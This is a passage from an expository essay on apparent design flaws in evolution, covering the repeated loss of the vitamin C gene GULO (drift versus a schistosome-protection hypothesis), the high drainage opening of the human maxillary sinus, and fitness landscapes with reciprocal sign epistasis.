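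Lemurs and their relatives have a working gene. Their line separated about 70 million years ago from the haplorhines, the branch of primates that includes tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans. Mansueto and Good found 59 single-letter DNA changes that distinguish the haplorhines' remnant of the gene. The simplest explanation is that the gene broke once, in an ancestor of all haplorhines, and they inherited the damage. The remnants in humans and Neanderthals differ by only four letters.

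Biologists can also estimate from the DNA when GULO broke. Selection removes most mutations that alter a working gene's protein, but once the gene is broken, those mutations accumulate as fast as any others. The excess over a working version therefore indicates how long ago the gene stopped working. This method dates the loss of GULO to about 61 million years ago in anthropoid primates and about 14 million years ago in guinea pigs. Nobody knows what the first damaging mutation was in either case.

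Several other groups lost the gene separately:

| Group | Approximate age of the loss | What remains of GULO |
|---|---|---|
| Teleosts (most living fish) | 200–210 million years | No trace in any fully sequenced genome |
| Anthropoid primates | 61 million years | Five or six of 12 exons |
| Guinea pigs | 14 million years | Exons 1 and 5 and part of exon 6 missing |
| *Pteropus* fruit bats | Under 3 million years | A long stretch of sequence, with disabling mutations in some species |

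Some songbirds cannot make vitamin C either. Teleosts probably do lack the gene, because the search that found no copy in them readily finds one in sturgeon and even in a sea squirt, a distant relative of vertebrates.

### Why the last step is the one that fails

In every case that Drouin and colleagues reviewed, the animals had lost GULO rather than any of the five enzymes before it. Losing GULO stops only the production of vitamin C, but the other enzymes have further uses. Gluconolactonase, for example, also takes part in the pentose phosphate pathway, one of the cell's main ways of processing sugar. Mutations also break the genes for these enzymes, but the loss would cause other damage whatever the animal eats, so selection removes the broken copies.

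More than 200 million years after teleosts lost GULO, zebrafish, salmon and flounder still have the gene for gluconolactonase. *Multiple independent L-gulonolactone oxidase (GULO) gene losses* reports that animals without GULO usually keep the rest of the vitamin C pathway, even though they can no longer make the vitamin.

### A harmless loss that spread by chance

If food always supplies enough vitamin C, an animal without a working GULO gene survives and reproduces as well as one with it. Selection then no longer removes broken copies of the gene, a condition biologists call relaxed selection, so these copies can spread by drift.

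The main evidence is that wild primates eat a great deal of the vitamin. The recommended intake for adults in the United States is about 1 milligram a day per kilogram of body weight. Drouin and colleagues cite estimates that gorillas eat 20 to 30 milligrams per kilogram a day, howler monkeys 88 and spider monkeys 106. But the human figure is a poor guide to what monkeys need. Grădinaru and Popa (2025), in *Vitamin C*, give daily requirements of 10 milligrams per kilogram for baboons and 23 to 35 for macaques and squirrel monkeys. If spider monkeys need as much as squirrel monkeys, they eat three or four times their requirement, not the hundred times that the human figure implies. If gorillas need as much as macaques, they have little to spare.

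Drouin and colleagues add that no species without the enzyme is known to live on food poor in vitamin C, such as seeds alone. This is expected whatever caused the loss, because a species that lost the gene and then switched to such food would have died of scurvy. Modern diets therefore cannot show what primates ate 61 million years ago, when the gene stopped working.

Kimura's formula shows how small the cost must have been for drift to do the job. In an idealised population of 10,000, a new broken copy with no effect on fitness has a chance of fixation of one in 20,000. If each broken copy instead costs 0.1 percent, s is −0.001 and the formula gives

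u = (1 − e^(0.002)) / (1 − e^(40)) ≈ 8.5 × 10^(−21)

or about one in 10^20. The formula assumes that an animal with two broken copies pays twice as much as an animal with one. More realistically, one working copy makes enough of the enzyme, so the loss is recessive and its first carriers pay nothing. Kimura's method for recessive variants covers that case. If animals with two broken copies have 0.2 percent fewer offspring and the rest pay nothing, the chance is about 1.7 × 10^(−20), only double the earlier figure. The difference is small because most animals have two broken copies once such copies are common.

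If even two in every thousand primates without the enzyme had died of scurvy before breeding, drift would almost certainly not have fixed the loss in a population of 10,000. It could have done so in a much smaller population, such as one of 500, where a mutation that lowers survival by 0.1 percent per copy has about a third of a neutral mutation's chance of becoming fixed. Geneticists have no good estimate of the size of the population in which the gene broke, so the loss could have been slightly harmful.

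If the gene is neutral, we can also estimate how fast a population should lose it. A population of N animals has 2N copies of the gene, and each new neutral mutation has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to all of them, so the population size cancels out. The population loses the gene at the rate at which individual copies break. GULO's protein has 440 amino acids, which take 1,320 letters of DNA. If one copying error occurs per 100 million letters per generation, and one error in ten disables the protein, a mutation that will eventually spread to the whole population arises about once in 760,000 generations, or three million years for animals with a four-year generation.

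*Pteropus* bats fit that timescale. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Loss of Vitamin C Biosynthesis Ability in Bats*, sequenced part of GULO in 16 bat species and found it broken in five. They divided the rate of mutations that alter the protein by the rate of those that leave it unchanged. This ratio is close to 0 when selection strictly preserves a protein and about 1 when the protein no longer matters. In *Pteropus* it was 0.65, which was not significantly different from 1. These bats have existed for about three million years, and some have already lost the gene. In other bats, selection still seems to protect it, though less strictly than in related mammals.

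Lemurs are harder to explain, because if GULO had been useless to them, they should have lost it many times over in 70 million years. *Scientists finally learned why human bodies stopped making vitamin C* (2025) reports that Michalis Agathocleous, a biologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, also wondered why so many species with plenty of vitamin C in their food still have a working GULO gene. A defender of neutrality can answer that a diet rich in vitamin C on average may still fall short in some years, and that this happened to the ancestors of lemurs but not to those of monkeys. That may be right, but nobody has independent evidence of such a difference.

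### Scurvy, and why the gene does not come back

If a mutation has only recently turned off a gene, without damaging the code for its protein, another single mutation might turn it back on. But nothing protects a silent gene from further damage. In the large flying fox, a *Pteropus* bat, the parts of GULO that Drouin and colleagues discuss look intact, yet the protein would differ from that of 11 other mammals at eight positions where those mammals are all identical. Drouin and colleagues suggest that too many mutations would have to be reversed to repair the gene.

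In humans, it is practically impossible for mutations to repair the gene, because some of its exons are missing and changes to single DNA letters cannot restore them. The missing exons would have to reappear in the right places, and the remaining ones would need many corrections. None of these changes would help the carrier until the enzyme worked again, so selection could not accumulate them one by one.

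The inability to make vitamin C became harmful when people began to live for months on food without it. According to Grădinaru and Popa, the human body stores about 1.5 grams of the vitamin and loses about 3 percent of its store each day. At that rate, a person who eats none has 600 milligrams left after a month and about 100 after three months. This agrees with *Unusual Micronutrient Deficiencies as Causes of Anemia*, which puts the first symptoms of scurvy one to three months after the deficiency begins. Going without fruit was therefore harmless for a week but could be fatal on an ocean voyage. Mansueto and Good recount that the naval doctor James Lind gave oranges and lemons to some scurvy patients, who recovered within about six days. According to Drouin and colleagues, changes of diet in human history led to millions of deaths from scurvy.

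Sailors suffered from scurvy about 61 million years after their primate ancestors lost the enzyme needed to make vitamin C, so their scurvy could not have helped a working copy of the gene spread among early primates.

### Earlier proposals that the loss was useful

Some biologists think that losing GULO was an advantage. The last reaction in making vitamin C produces hydrogen peroxide and uses up glutathione, a substance that protects cells. One proposal is that animals that get their vitamin C from food benefit by avoiding both effects.

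Drouin and colleagues reject this idea because they believe that some bats and songbirds regained the ability. If losing the gene were beneficial, they argue, selection would have acted against animals that got it back. The argument is weak for bats, because the species that make vitamin C today probably never lost the ability. Researchers tested the livers of 34 bat species in the 1970s, found no GULO activity and concluded that no bat could make the vitamin. When two other species turned out to have a working gene, it looked as if they had regained it. Cui and colleagues published their wider survey a few months after Drouin's review. They compared living species to reconstruct the gene of the common ancestor of the bats in their sample, found only two changes in its protein, and concluded that this ancestor could presumably make vitamin C.

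The evidence that some songbirds regained the ability to make vitamin C comes from their family tree. Crows and treepies make the vitamin, but their closest relatives in the sample do not, and the same is true of a group of babblers. Drouin and colleagues infer at least two recoveries, but that count depends on treating recoveries as about as likely as losses. If losses are much more common, several separate losses could have produced the same pattern.

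Even if some birds did regain the ability to make vitamin C, this would count only against the claim that the benefit of losing it outweighs the costs in every species at all times. GULO produces peroxide wherever it works, but an animal whose food sometimes contains too little vitamin C may still be better off with the enzyme. Drouin and colleagues reply that these birds eat much the same things as relatives that cannot make the vitamin, but their categories, such as "insectivores and frugivores", are too broad to show whether a bird's food ever contains too little of it.

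Vitamin C can be made without producing peroxide. Wheeler and colleagues report in *Evolution of alternative biosynthetic pathways for vitamin C following plastid acquisition* that plants and algae carry out the last step with a very similar enzyme that does not produce this harmful by-product. An engineer worried about peroxide could have given animals the plant enzyme.

Hornung and Biesalski (2019), in *Glut-1 explains the evolutionary advantage of the loss of endogenous vitamin C-synthesis*, argue that recycling explains why losing the ability to make vitamin C was an advantage. Human red blood cells take up used vitamin C through a transport protein, while the red cells of pigs, which make their own vitamin C, do not. *Redox Properties of Human Erythrocytes Are Adapted for Vitamin C Recycling* adds that a second protein involved in recycling is abundant on the red cells of humans and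 guinea pigs but absent in mice and rats. These findings are good evidence that animals without GULO have become better at conserving the vitamin, but weaker evidence that this explains the loss, because selection would also favour recycling in animals that had already lost the gene by chance.

Grădinaru and Popa also list a retrovirus and radiation among the proposed causes. Either could explain how one copy of the gene broke, but not why the broken version then replaced the working one throughout the population.

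### Starving a parasite

In *Loss of vitamin C biosynthesis protects from the pathology of a parasitic infection* (2025), Agathocleous and his colleagues make a newer proposal, which has experimental support. They argue that low vitamin C protects animals from schistosomes, flatworms that live in the blood. Larvae in contaminated fresh water enter through the skin, and the adults then lay eggs inside the host for years. The eggs cause the disease, schistosomiasis, so worms that cannot lay eggs do little harm. *An improved medium for in vitro studies of female reproduction and oviposition* reports that about 80 percent of the eggs lodge in organs, where they lead to inflammation and scarring.

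Earlier experiments had hinted that the worms need vitamin C from their host. The Star's *Why humans can’t make vitamin C in our bodies* (2026) mentions a 1944 experiment in which schistosomes produced malformed eggs inside guinea pigs fed no vitamin C. In 2019, *Systematically improved in vitro culture conditions reveal new insights* reported that a culture medium with added vitamin C, red blood cells and cholesterol kept *Schistosoma mansoni* laying eggs in the laboratory, which a standard medium could not do.

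Agathocleous and his colleagues infected normal mice and mice lacking Gulo, the mouse version of the gene, with *S. mansoni*. The normal mice developed swollen livers and spleens, with clusters of immune cells around the eggs. New Atlas' *Humans stopped producing our own Vitamin C to fight parasitic infections* reports that the worms also grew normally in the mice without Gulo, which were fed a low-vitamin C diet, but the females could not produce mature eggs. Without the vitamin, the worms could not remove certain chemical marks from the proteins that package their DNA, and the cells that supply the egg with yolk failed to develop. The mice without Gulo passed few or no eggs in their faeces, so they hardly transmitted the infection.

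UT Southwestern's *Loss of vitamin C synthesis protects animals from schistosomiasis* (2025) reports that most of the infected normal mice died, but only 5 percent of those without the gene did. Mice that got no vitamin C developed scurvy, so the researchers also tried intermittent doses, giving some mice the vitamin before infection and for the first few weeks afterwards. The Star reports that these mice avoided scurvy, their livers did not swell, and their spleens grew far less than those of normal mice. Agathocleous explains that the worms lay eggs every day and need a constant supply of the vitamin, while scurvy takes months to develop.

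The experiment shows convincingly that low vitamin C can save an infected mouse. It is weaker evidence about the gene, because losing GULO protects an animal only if its food is also short of vitamin C. A primate that eats several times its requirement every day would have plenty of the vitamin in its blood with or without the gene, and so would the worms infecting it. All humans lack the enzyme, yet about 250 million people have schistosomiasis. The parasite explanation therefore requires that our ancestors' food sometimes lacked vitamin C for weeks but rarely for months, whereas the neutral explanation requires that it almost never ran short for long enough to cause harm.

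If such shortages did occur, the benefit could have been large, but only for animals with two broken copies of the gene, because an animal with one working copy still makes the vitamin. If lacking the enzyme raised fitness by 5 percent after subtracting any harm from scurvy, the approximation for recessive variants gives a new broken copy about a 0.17 percent chance of spreading to an entire population of 10,000. That is about 35 times the chance for a neutral mutation, though more than 99 percent of such mutations would still disappear.

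### Whether the parasites were there

Schistosomes can explain the loss in primates only if they, or other parasites with the same need, were infecting primates about 61 million years ago. *Whole-genome sequence of the bovine blood fluke Schistosoma bovis supports interspecific hybridization* cites estimates that schistosomes originated 15 to 20 million years ago. Fossils of the snails that carry *S. mansoni*, the worm in the experiment, suggest that the worm is no more than two to five million years old, which would place its origin more than 50 million years after the loss.

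The dates are uncertain because soft-bodied worms rarely leave fossils. *DNA-Sequence Variation Among Schistosoma mekongi Populations and Related Taxa* reports two estimates of when an Asian schistosome split from the African ones: 24 to 70 million years ago, based on the rate at which DNA changes, and 12 million years ago, based on geography and the history of the hosts. Only the upper end of the DNA-based range would put schistosomes in the right period. The wider family, which includes parasites of birds, may be much older, and *Scratching the Itch* discusses whether it arose from blood flukes of turtles.

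Guinea pigs lost the gene about 14 million years ago. Schistosomes may well have existed then, but not where guinea pigs lived. Guinea pigs come from South America, while *Phylogenomics and Diversification of the Schistosomatidae Based on Targeted Sequence Capture* places *Schistosoma* in a branch of African and Eurasian parasites. For the idea to apply more generally, other worms or microbes would also have to take vitamin C from their host. Agathocleous told The Star that his team does not yet know whether the effect is specific to schistosomes or extends to many parasites.

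He also accepts that the loss may have been neutral, because researchers cannot formally test whether selection favoured it in ancient primates. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a recognisable pattern, but later mutations and reshuffling erase that pattern in far less than 61 million years. Deborah Good, who helped to trace the primate gene, is more confident. She thinks there is enough evidence that the loss brought some advantage, and that parasite protection could be part of it.

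The neutral explanation does not depend on a particular parasite, and it explains why the loss occurred in such different animals, including fish that lost the gene long before primates existed. It has most trouble explaining why lemurs and many other animals have kept the gene for so long when their diet supposedly makes it useless. A strong experiment supports the parasite explanation, but there is no evidence that a suitable parasite and the necessary vitamin C shortages were present together in any lineage when it lost the gene. For primates, a neutral or nearly neutral loss remains the better-supported explanation. Parasites could still have contributed to the loss in particular lineages, and neither songbirds that regained the gene nor lemurs that kept it would be evidence against that.

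### Is the missing enzyme a design flaw?

According to the New Atlas headline, humans stopped making vitamin C "to fight parasitic infections", which makes the loss sound planned. No early primate stopped making the vitamin for a purpose. A mutation broke the gene and, if Agathocleous and his colleagues are right, animals with two broken copies happened to survive infections better. Selection would have favoured those animals just as strongly even if the loss had been certain to kill sailors later.

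The two explanations differ on whether the loss was an improvement. If it was neutral, primates with and without GULO were equally fit, and selection played no part in the loss. If parasites drove it, the loss raised fitness in the conditions of the time, but it was not necessarily the best possible defence. A gene that became less active during an infection and recovered afterwards would protect against both worms and scurvy. GULO's output can vary, since the two bat species with a working gene make four to six times less of its product than mice do. It is unknown whether a mutation ever produced a version of the gene in primates that responds to infection.

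People today would clearly survive longer on food without vitamin C if they had a working copy of GULO like a lemur's. Whether lacking one is a design flaw depends on what harm a working copy would do. It would produce some hydrogen peroxide, which most mammals tolerate. It would also keep vitamin C high in people with schistosomiasis, but their food usually does that already. The loss is therefore probably a flaw wherever schistosomes are absent, though a small one for anybody who can get an orange, which supplies most of a day's requirement. Where the worms are common and fresh food is scarce for part of the year, lacking the enzyme might conceivably prevent more deaths than it causes, but nobody has measured this in people.

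## A structure suited to another posture: how the human sinuses drain

The inability to make vitamin C became dangerous when people changed what they ate. A change of posture may similarly have made it harder for the maxillary sinuses, the air-filled spaces behind the cheeks, to drain. Each drains through a hole near its top, which is a poor position when the head is upright but may have suited ancestors that walked on all fours.

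### A drain near the top

The maxillary sinuses are the largest of the four pairs of air spaces in the bones around the nose. *Expert consensus on odontogenic maxillary sinusitis multi-disciplinary treatment* gives their average volume as 15 to 20 millilitres, a little over a tablespoon. The floor of each sinus lies just above the roots of the upper back teeth. The sinus's natural opening, the ostium, is high on its inner wall and leads into the nasal cavity. İncebeyaz and Öztaş (2024), in *Evaluation of osteomeatal complex by cone-beam computed tomography*, measured 292 sinuses on scans of dental patients. The ostium was about 3 millimetres wide and on average 30 millimetres above the lowest point of the sinus.

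The lining of the sinus produces mucus, which traps dust and microbes, and is covered in cilia, microscopic hairs that beat in coordination. *Definition and management of odontogenic maxillary sinusitis* (Kim, 2019) describes how the cilia carry the mucus against gravity and out through the ostium, the sinus's opening into the nose. The mucus then passes to the back of the nose and is swallowed. If the cilia slow down or something blocks the ostium, mucus stays in the sinus and the lining may become inflamed, a condition called sinusitis. Doctors usually call it chronic when it lasts more than 12 weeks.

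The American biologist Nathan Lents made the arrangement well known in his book *Human Errors* (2018). A school lesson by Vazquez (2021), in *Welcome to the VERY Weird Human Convention*, reprints the passage in which Lents asks what kind of plumber would put a drainpipe anywhere but at the bottom of a chamber. He accepts that cilia can propel the mucus upwards, but they have to work much harder when it thickens, which happens in cold or dry air, when it carries a lot of dust or pollen, and during bacterial infections. Lents attributes the arrangement to the shortening of the face. As early primates came to rely less on smell and more on sight, the snout shrank and the cavities inside it had to fit into a smaller space.

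Others blame upright posture. In *Thought Experiments and the Ostia of Paranasal Sinuses*, Caparas (2017) lists the position of the sinus openings, along with haemorrhoids and chronic back pain, among the problems caused by walking on two legs. He reasons about gravity but reports no measurements.

If human sinuses drain poorly because the face is short, long-faced mammals should have the ostium somewhere else, but if posture is the cause, they could have it in much the same place and their sinuses would drain well because they hold their heads differently.

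### Chimpanzees, horses and monkeys without the sinus

Lents writes in *Essay on Human Body Flaws* (2018) that the chimpanzee's maxillary sinus drains from near the bottom, and that gravity helps drain the sinuses of dogs, cats and apes. He gives no measurements. The claim about chimpanzees is doubtful, because in all living apes, as in humans, this sinus occupies the whole of the upper jaw bone and opens into the middle meatus, a passage partway up the side wall of the nasal cavity. An opening there is unlikely to be near the floor of a sinus that extends down towards the teeth. The chimpanzee's opening may still be closer to the sinus floor than the human one, but confirming that would require measurements like those of İncebeyaz and Öztaş.

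Lents also says, correctly, that orangutans lost two of the four kinds of sinus. But according to Smithsonian magazine's *Clues to Ape (and Human) Evolution Can Be Seen in Sinuses*, the missing ones are those in the forehead and between the eyes. Orangutans still have maxillary sinuses, so their losses are not evidence of where a maxillary sinus should drain.

Lents is also wrong that humans have the most reduced sinuses of all primates. Most Old World monkeys, the group that includes baboons and macaques, have no maxillary sinus. Rae (2008), in *Paranasal pneumatization in extant and fossil Cercopithecoidea*, examined living and fossil skulls, some by CT scan. *Victoriapithecus*, an early fossil relative of the group, had no sinuses, which suggests that the maxillary sinus disappeared at the group's origin. It later returned at least twice, once in the line that led to macaques and once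 or twice among extinct leaf monkeys.

Rae concludes that these monkeys suppressed the sinus without completely losing the ability to form it. Unlike the broken vitamin C gene, the genes involved in forming a sinus presumably have other functions, so selection would have preserved them while the sinus was absent.

Four-legged mammals fit the posture explanation better than the short-face one. In all 19 CT datasets in *The sinonasal communication in the horse*, the sinuses opened into the middle meatus, as the human maxillary sinus does, although a horse has one of the longest faces of any mammal. *Anatomic and histological analysis in a goat model* describes the goat's maxillary sinus as similar to the human one, a slender pyramid that fills the upper jaw bone. The shape of the face may still have made drainage worse. *Impaired Air Conditioning within the Nasal Cavity in Flat-Faced Homo*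 (Nishimura, Mori and colleagues, 2016) reports that the face became flatter and the nasal cavity higher within our genus. A taller face could leave more of the sinus below its opening.

Vets regularly treat horses for sinusitis, so the caption in Vazquez's lesson that calls colds and sinus infections "unheard of in other animals" is wrong. The horse scans also showed fluid at the bottom of some sinus compartments in 12 of the 19 datasets, but it was watery and tinged with blood and may have collected after death, so it is poor evidence about living horses. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster that interviewed Lents in 2018, reported the milder claim that humans get more respiratory infections than other animals because human sinuses drain from the top. Even if the rates do differ, that could also be because people live in crowds, spend the winter indoors and report their symptoms.

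Lents's strongest claim is that the maxillary sinuses are probably responsible for most of the colds a person ever has. Poor drainage can't explain the colds, because viruses cause them and the height of the ostium doesn't affect whether someone inhales a virus. The height could affect how long mucus stays in the sinus afterwards and whether bacteria then multiply there. *Rhinosinusitis* (Romano, Anselmo-Lima and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adults may have two to five colds a year and that 0.5 to 2 percent of these lead to a bacterial infection. At those rates, an average adult would have one bacterial infection every 10 to 100 years, and poor drainage might explain some of them.

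### How the opening ends up so high

A sinus begins as a small pouch in the lining of the nasal cavity. Witmer explains in *The Phylogenetic History of Paranasal Air Sinuses* that the pouch pushes outwards into the neighbouring bone as cells at its advancing edge dissolve the bone. The mouth of the pouch, called the ostium, stays roughly where the pouch started, in the side wall of the nose, while the sinus expands outwards and downwards.

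*Accessory Maxillary Ostia* dates the start of the maxillary sinus to about the 17th week of pregnancy. Kim describes growth spurts from birth to age 3 and from 7 to 12, which coincide with the development of the permanent teeth. In İncebeyaz and Öztaş's scans, the ostium was about 25 millimetres above the sinus floor in patients under 18 and 32 millimetres above it in those aged 35 to 44, as expected if the floor sinks while the ostium stays in place. But the youngest group included only 11 sinuses, and the study compared different people instead of following the same ones as they grew.

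The way the sinus grows is enough to explain why the ostium is high. This explanation assumes only that a high opening did no serious harm, not that it was ever an advantage in itself.

It also complicates Lents's comparison with plumbing. The sinus can extend below the floor of the nose, especially after a person has lost the teeth beneath it. A hole at the bottom of such a sinus would lead towards the mouth. The lowest possible opening into the nose would be some way up the sinus wall, so fluid would still collect below it.

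### Treating patients with the head down

If gravity matters, a human sinus should empty better when the head is held like a four-legged animal's. Ford and colleagues (2011) tested this on the maxillary sinuses of human and goat cadavers. *A comparative study on quadrupedal and non-quadrupedal head position* (Kumar, Rai and colleagues, 2018) reports that the sinuses of both species drained significantly better in the four-legged position than upright. The goat result is more informative because it shows that poor drainage when upright does not depend on having a human face. But the experiment measured how well fluid runs out on its own, and in a healthy person cilia clear most of the mucus.

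In *Quadrupedal head position enhances recovery from chronic maxillary sinusitis*, Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2013) then tested the position on living patients. They randomly assigned 106 people with chronic maxillary sinusitis to six weeks of treatment with or without the head-down position. The head-down group improved more on both a quality-of-life questionnaire and CT scans. One patient in that group and nine in the other needed surgery because their symptoms persisted. If the groups were equal in size and the position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

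This is the best evidence that posture matters to patients, though it comes from one fairly small trial. Patients always know whether they have been putting their heads down, which may influence how they answer a questionnaire and whether they ask for an operation. It is less likely to influence scan results.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 patients in Bihar, India. All received an antibiotic, nasal sprays and allergy tablets, and 50 also spent 20 minutes in the head-down position every morning and afternoon. After six weeks, the average quality-of-life score had risen from 4.3 to 8.5 out of 10 in the head-down group and from 4.1 to 6.8 in the other. Again, one patient in the head-down group needed surgery, compared with nine in the other group.

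There are several reasons to give this study little weight:

- Kumar and colleagues call it double-blind, which is impossible for the patients in a trial of head position.
- They also call it randomised, but one group had 41 men and the other 22. Random assignment would produce such a large imbalance less than once in a thousand trials.
- They give the probability that chance explains the final difference in quality of life as 0.06 in the text and 0.006 in a table. The averages they report fit the smaller figure.
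- The introduction repeats sentences from Xiong's abstract almost word for word, and the numbers of operations are identical to Xiong's. The numbers could be a coincidence, but the study is not convincing as independent confirmation.

Even if the benefit is real, it might not come from better drainage. The patients in Bihar were using a steroid spray and a decongestant spray, and Kumar and colleagues note that a head-down position seems to be the most effective way to decongest the sinus openings. The position may therefore have helped the medicine enter the sinuses as well as helping mucus drain. A better trial would have both groups use their sprays in the same position and differ only in how they hold their heads afterwards.

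The dose is also surprisingly small, at 40 minutes a day, or about 4 percent of waking time. People already spend hours lying down, and when someone lies on one side, the inner wall of the upper sinus faces downwards, so gravity pulls mucus towards its ostium. It isn't obvious why another 40 minutes should make so much difference, unless the head-down position drains the sinuses much better than lying on one side or works in some other way.

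### The height of the opening and the effect of a lower one

İncebeyaz and Öztaş found no evidence that a high opening causes sinus disease. The opening, or ostium, was on average 29.4 millimetres above the floor in healthy sinuses and 30.4 in diseased ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.606). Width did differ, at 3.4 millimetres in healthy sinuses and 3.0 in diseased ones (p = 0.006), so the width of the opening seems to matter more than its height.

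The result is weaker evidence against the gravity explanation than it looks. Even the lowest ostium in the study was 15 millimetres above the floor, so the study compared high openings with slightly higher ones. The figures are also compatible with a true difference of nearly 3 millimetres. Most of the "diseased" sinuses had only a thickened lining or a harmless type of cyst. Weber and Hosemann (2015), in *Comprehensive review on endonasal endoscopic sinus surgery*, warn that CT scans show irrelevant swellings of the lining in up to 40 percent of the population.

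Surgeons have come closer to testing Lents's alternative, because for many years they cut a second hole low in the wall between the sinus and the nose, an operation called an inferior meatal antrostomy. It should have worked well if the height of the drain were the main problem, but the cilia still carry mucus past the new hole and up to the natural ostium. The result can be recirculation, in which mucus that leaves through the ostium re-enters the sinus through the lower hole and the cilia carry it up again.

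*Temporary Submucosal Inferior Maxillary Antrostomy* (Alromaih, Aloraini et al., 2023) reports that surgeons stopped cutting the low hole in one standard sinus operation because it caused more complications without added benefit. Since the 1980s, they have usually widened the natural ostium instead, following the Austrian surgeon Walter Messerklinger's work on how the sinuses drain. They still cut a low hole when they need to reach the bottom of the sinus. Alromaih and colleagues did so to remove a polyp from a 17-year-old, then covered the hole with a flap of lining so it would close. A year later, it had closed completely and the patient had no symptoms.

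Some people have a second opening without having had surgery. *Accessory Maxillary Ostia* reports one in 10 to 20 percent of the population and in up to 40 percent of patients with chronic maxillary sinusitis. The higher rate among patients fits the idea that recirculation causes disease, but nobody is sure whether people are born with these openings or acquire them. If infection can create them, the association is partly due to disease causing the openings.

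Surgeons do rely on gravity when the cilia have failed. In cystic fibrosis, for example, the mucus is so thick that the cilia can hardly move it. Widening the natural ostium may achieve little, since nothing brings the mucus up to it. Surgeons can instead perform a medial maxillectomy, one of the extended operations that Weber and Hosemann list for this sinus. It removes much of the inner wall, down to about the level of the nasal floor, so that mucus can run out and the patient can rinse the sinus. The evidence comes mainly from follow-up of treated patients, with no randomised trials, but the reasoning is sound. It also supports part of Lents's argument, that the high opening causes trouble when mucus becomes too thick for the cilia.

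Bad teeth can infect this sinus, as can poor drainage. Kim cites recent studies that attribute 30 to 40 percent of chronic maxillary sinusitis to the teeth. The roots of the upper back teeth are on average less than 2 millimetres from the sinus, and an infected root can spread bacteria directly into it, wherever the ostium is.

### What the sinuses are for

Whether another design would be better depends partly on what the sinuses do, and anatomists disagree about that. Koppe and Nagai, in *The Maxillary Sinus of Extant Catarrhine Primates*, found no accepted theory of their function and noted that many proposed functions were speculation. According to *The hidden anatomy of paranasal sinuses reveals biogeographically distinct morphotypes*, a study of armadillos, one of the leading hypotheses today is that the sinuses have no function and are a by-product of how bone grows.

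The nasal cavity warms and moistens air on its way to the lungs. Lents writes that the sinuses do this too, but that is unlikely. Witmer describes mammalian sinuses as dead-air spaces, which exchange air with the nose only very slowly. But in birds, and probably in some dinosaurs, part of the sinus system lies among the jaw muscles, and each jaw movement pumps air through it.

The anthropologist Nathan Holton and his colleagues, who studied faces of African and European origin, offer a more promising suggestion. The University of Iowa's *UI study reveals that maxillary sinuses make room for different nose shapes* reports their conclusion that the sinuses act as a kind of cushion. If the nose evolves a different width, for instance, the sinus can shrink or expand to compensate while the rest of the face stays the same. This would make the sinuses useful when noses change over many generations,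 but natural selection could not have preserved them for that future benefit.

If the sinus has no benefit, the best alternative may be a much smaller one or none. Baboons live without it, though their faces differ from human faces in many other ways.

### Poor from the start, or poor since the change

A trait can perform badly because it never worked well, or because the animal now uses it in different conditions, which biologists call a mismatch. The human sinus opening is probably a mismatch. Horses have the opening in the same part of the nose, and the goat's similar sinus drained well in a goat's normal posture but less well upright. The blind spot is not a mismatch, because it impairs an eye however the animal lives.

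The poor drainage of the sinuses in upright humans shows that natural selection did not adapt them in advance to a change of posture, as one would expect of a process without foresight. It also shows that selection has not moved the drainage opening since, although human ancestors have walked upright for at least four million years. It is not evidence that selection produced a poor design in four-legged mammals.

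Lents is right that the ostium is high and that gravity does not help the sinus drain when a person is upright. Xiong's trial provides some evidence that this slows recovery in people who are already ill. But healthy cilia can move mucus up to the ostium, and the evidence does not support his claims that chimpanzees have a low ostium or that the human one causes most colds.

Whether the high ostium is a design flaw depends on the alternative. A low hole alone is no improvement, because when surgeons made one, the mucus recirculated. A low ostium with cilia that beat towards it might work better, and the sinuses in the forehead already have a similar arrangement that drains downwards. Nobody knows what else in the face would have to change to give the maxillary sinus such a drain. For now, it is reasonable to call the high ostium a probable flaw in an upright animal, though a minor one for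 most people.

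## Local optima: when every small change makes things worse

A low opening in the maxillary sinus might work well with cilia that beat towards it, but whichever of the two changes appeared first would have to spread through the population without the other. An organism can therefore keep a worse design even when a better one is only two mutations away.

### A landscape with two peaks

A fitness landscape is a map that gives each possible genotype its fitness, with neighbours one mutation apart. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. Suppose a bacterium, which carries one copy of each gene, has two genes with two versions each:

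| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | None |
| Ab | 0.98 | ab, AB |
| aB | 0.97 | ab, AB |
| AB | 1.05 | None |

A large population in which every cell has genotype ab stays at ab. Mutation A alone lowers fitness by 2 percent and mutation B alone by 3 percent, so neither has a realistic chance of fixation, although the two together would raise fitness by 5 percent. The genotype ab is a local optimum, or peak, and AB is the global optimum among the four genotypes. The population can get from ab to AB only by luck, for instance if drift carries it through one of the less fit genotypes, Ab or aB.

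Where a population ends up also depends on where it starts. Both neighbours of Ab are fitter than it is, AB by about 7 percent and ab by about 2 percent. A beneficial mutation's chance of fixation is about twice its advantage, so if both mutations are equally common, a population at Ab moves to AB about 78 percent of the time. Otherwise it moves to ab and gets stuck there.

### How mutations interact

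Mutation A is harmful in a cell with b, but in a cell with B it raises fitness from 0.97 to 1.05. Biologists call this epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on other genes. Without epistasis, AB would have a fitness of 1 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.95.

Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes*, distinguish three kinds:

- In magnitude epistasis, one mutation changes the size of another's effect, but a helpful mutation stays helpful and a harmful one stays harmful.
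- In simple sign epistasis, one of the two mutations switches between helpful and harmful depending on the other.
- In reciprocal sign epistasis, both mutations switch, as A and B do in the table.

Simple sign epistasis does not trap a population. If aB had a fitness of 1.02 instead of 0.97, A would still be harmful without B, but B would be helpful by itself, so the population could acquire B first and then A.

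Frank Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. Suppose no two genotypes have exactly the same fitness and, of all the routes between two peaks, choose the one whose lowest point is highest. From that lowest genotype, the route leads uphill in both directions, through two different mutations. If the genotype with both mutations were fitter than the lowest one, the route could go through it instead and its lowest point would be higher. Since we chose the best route, the double mutant must be less fit. Each mutation is therefore helpful alone and harmful when the other is present, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

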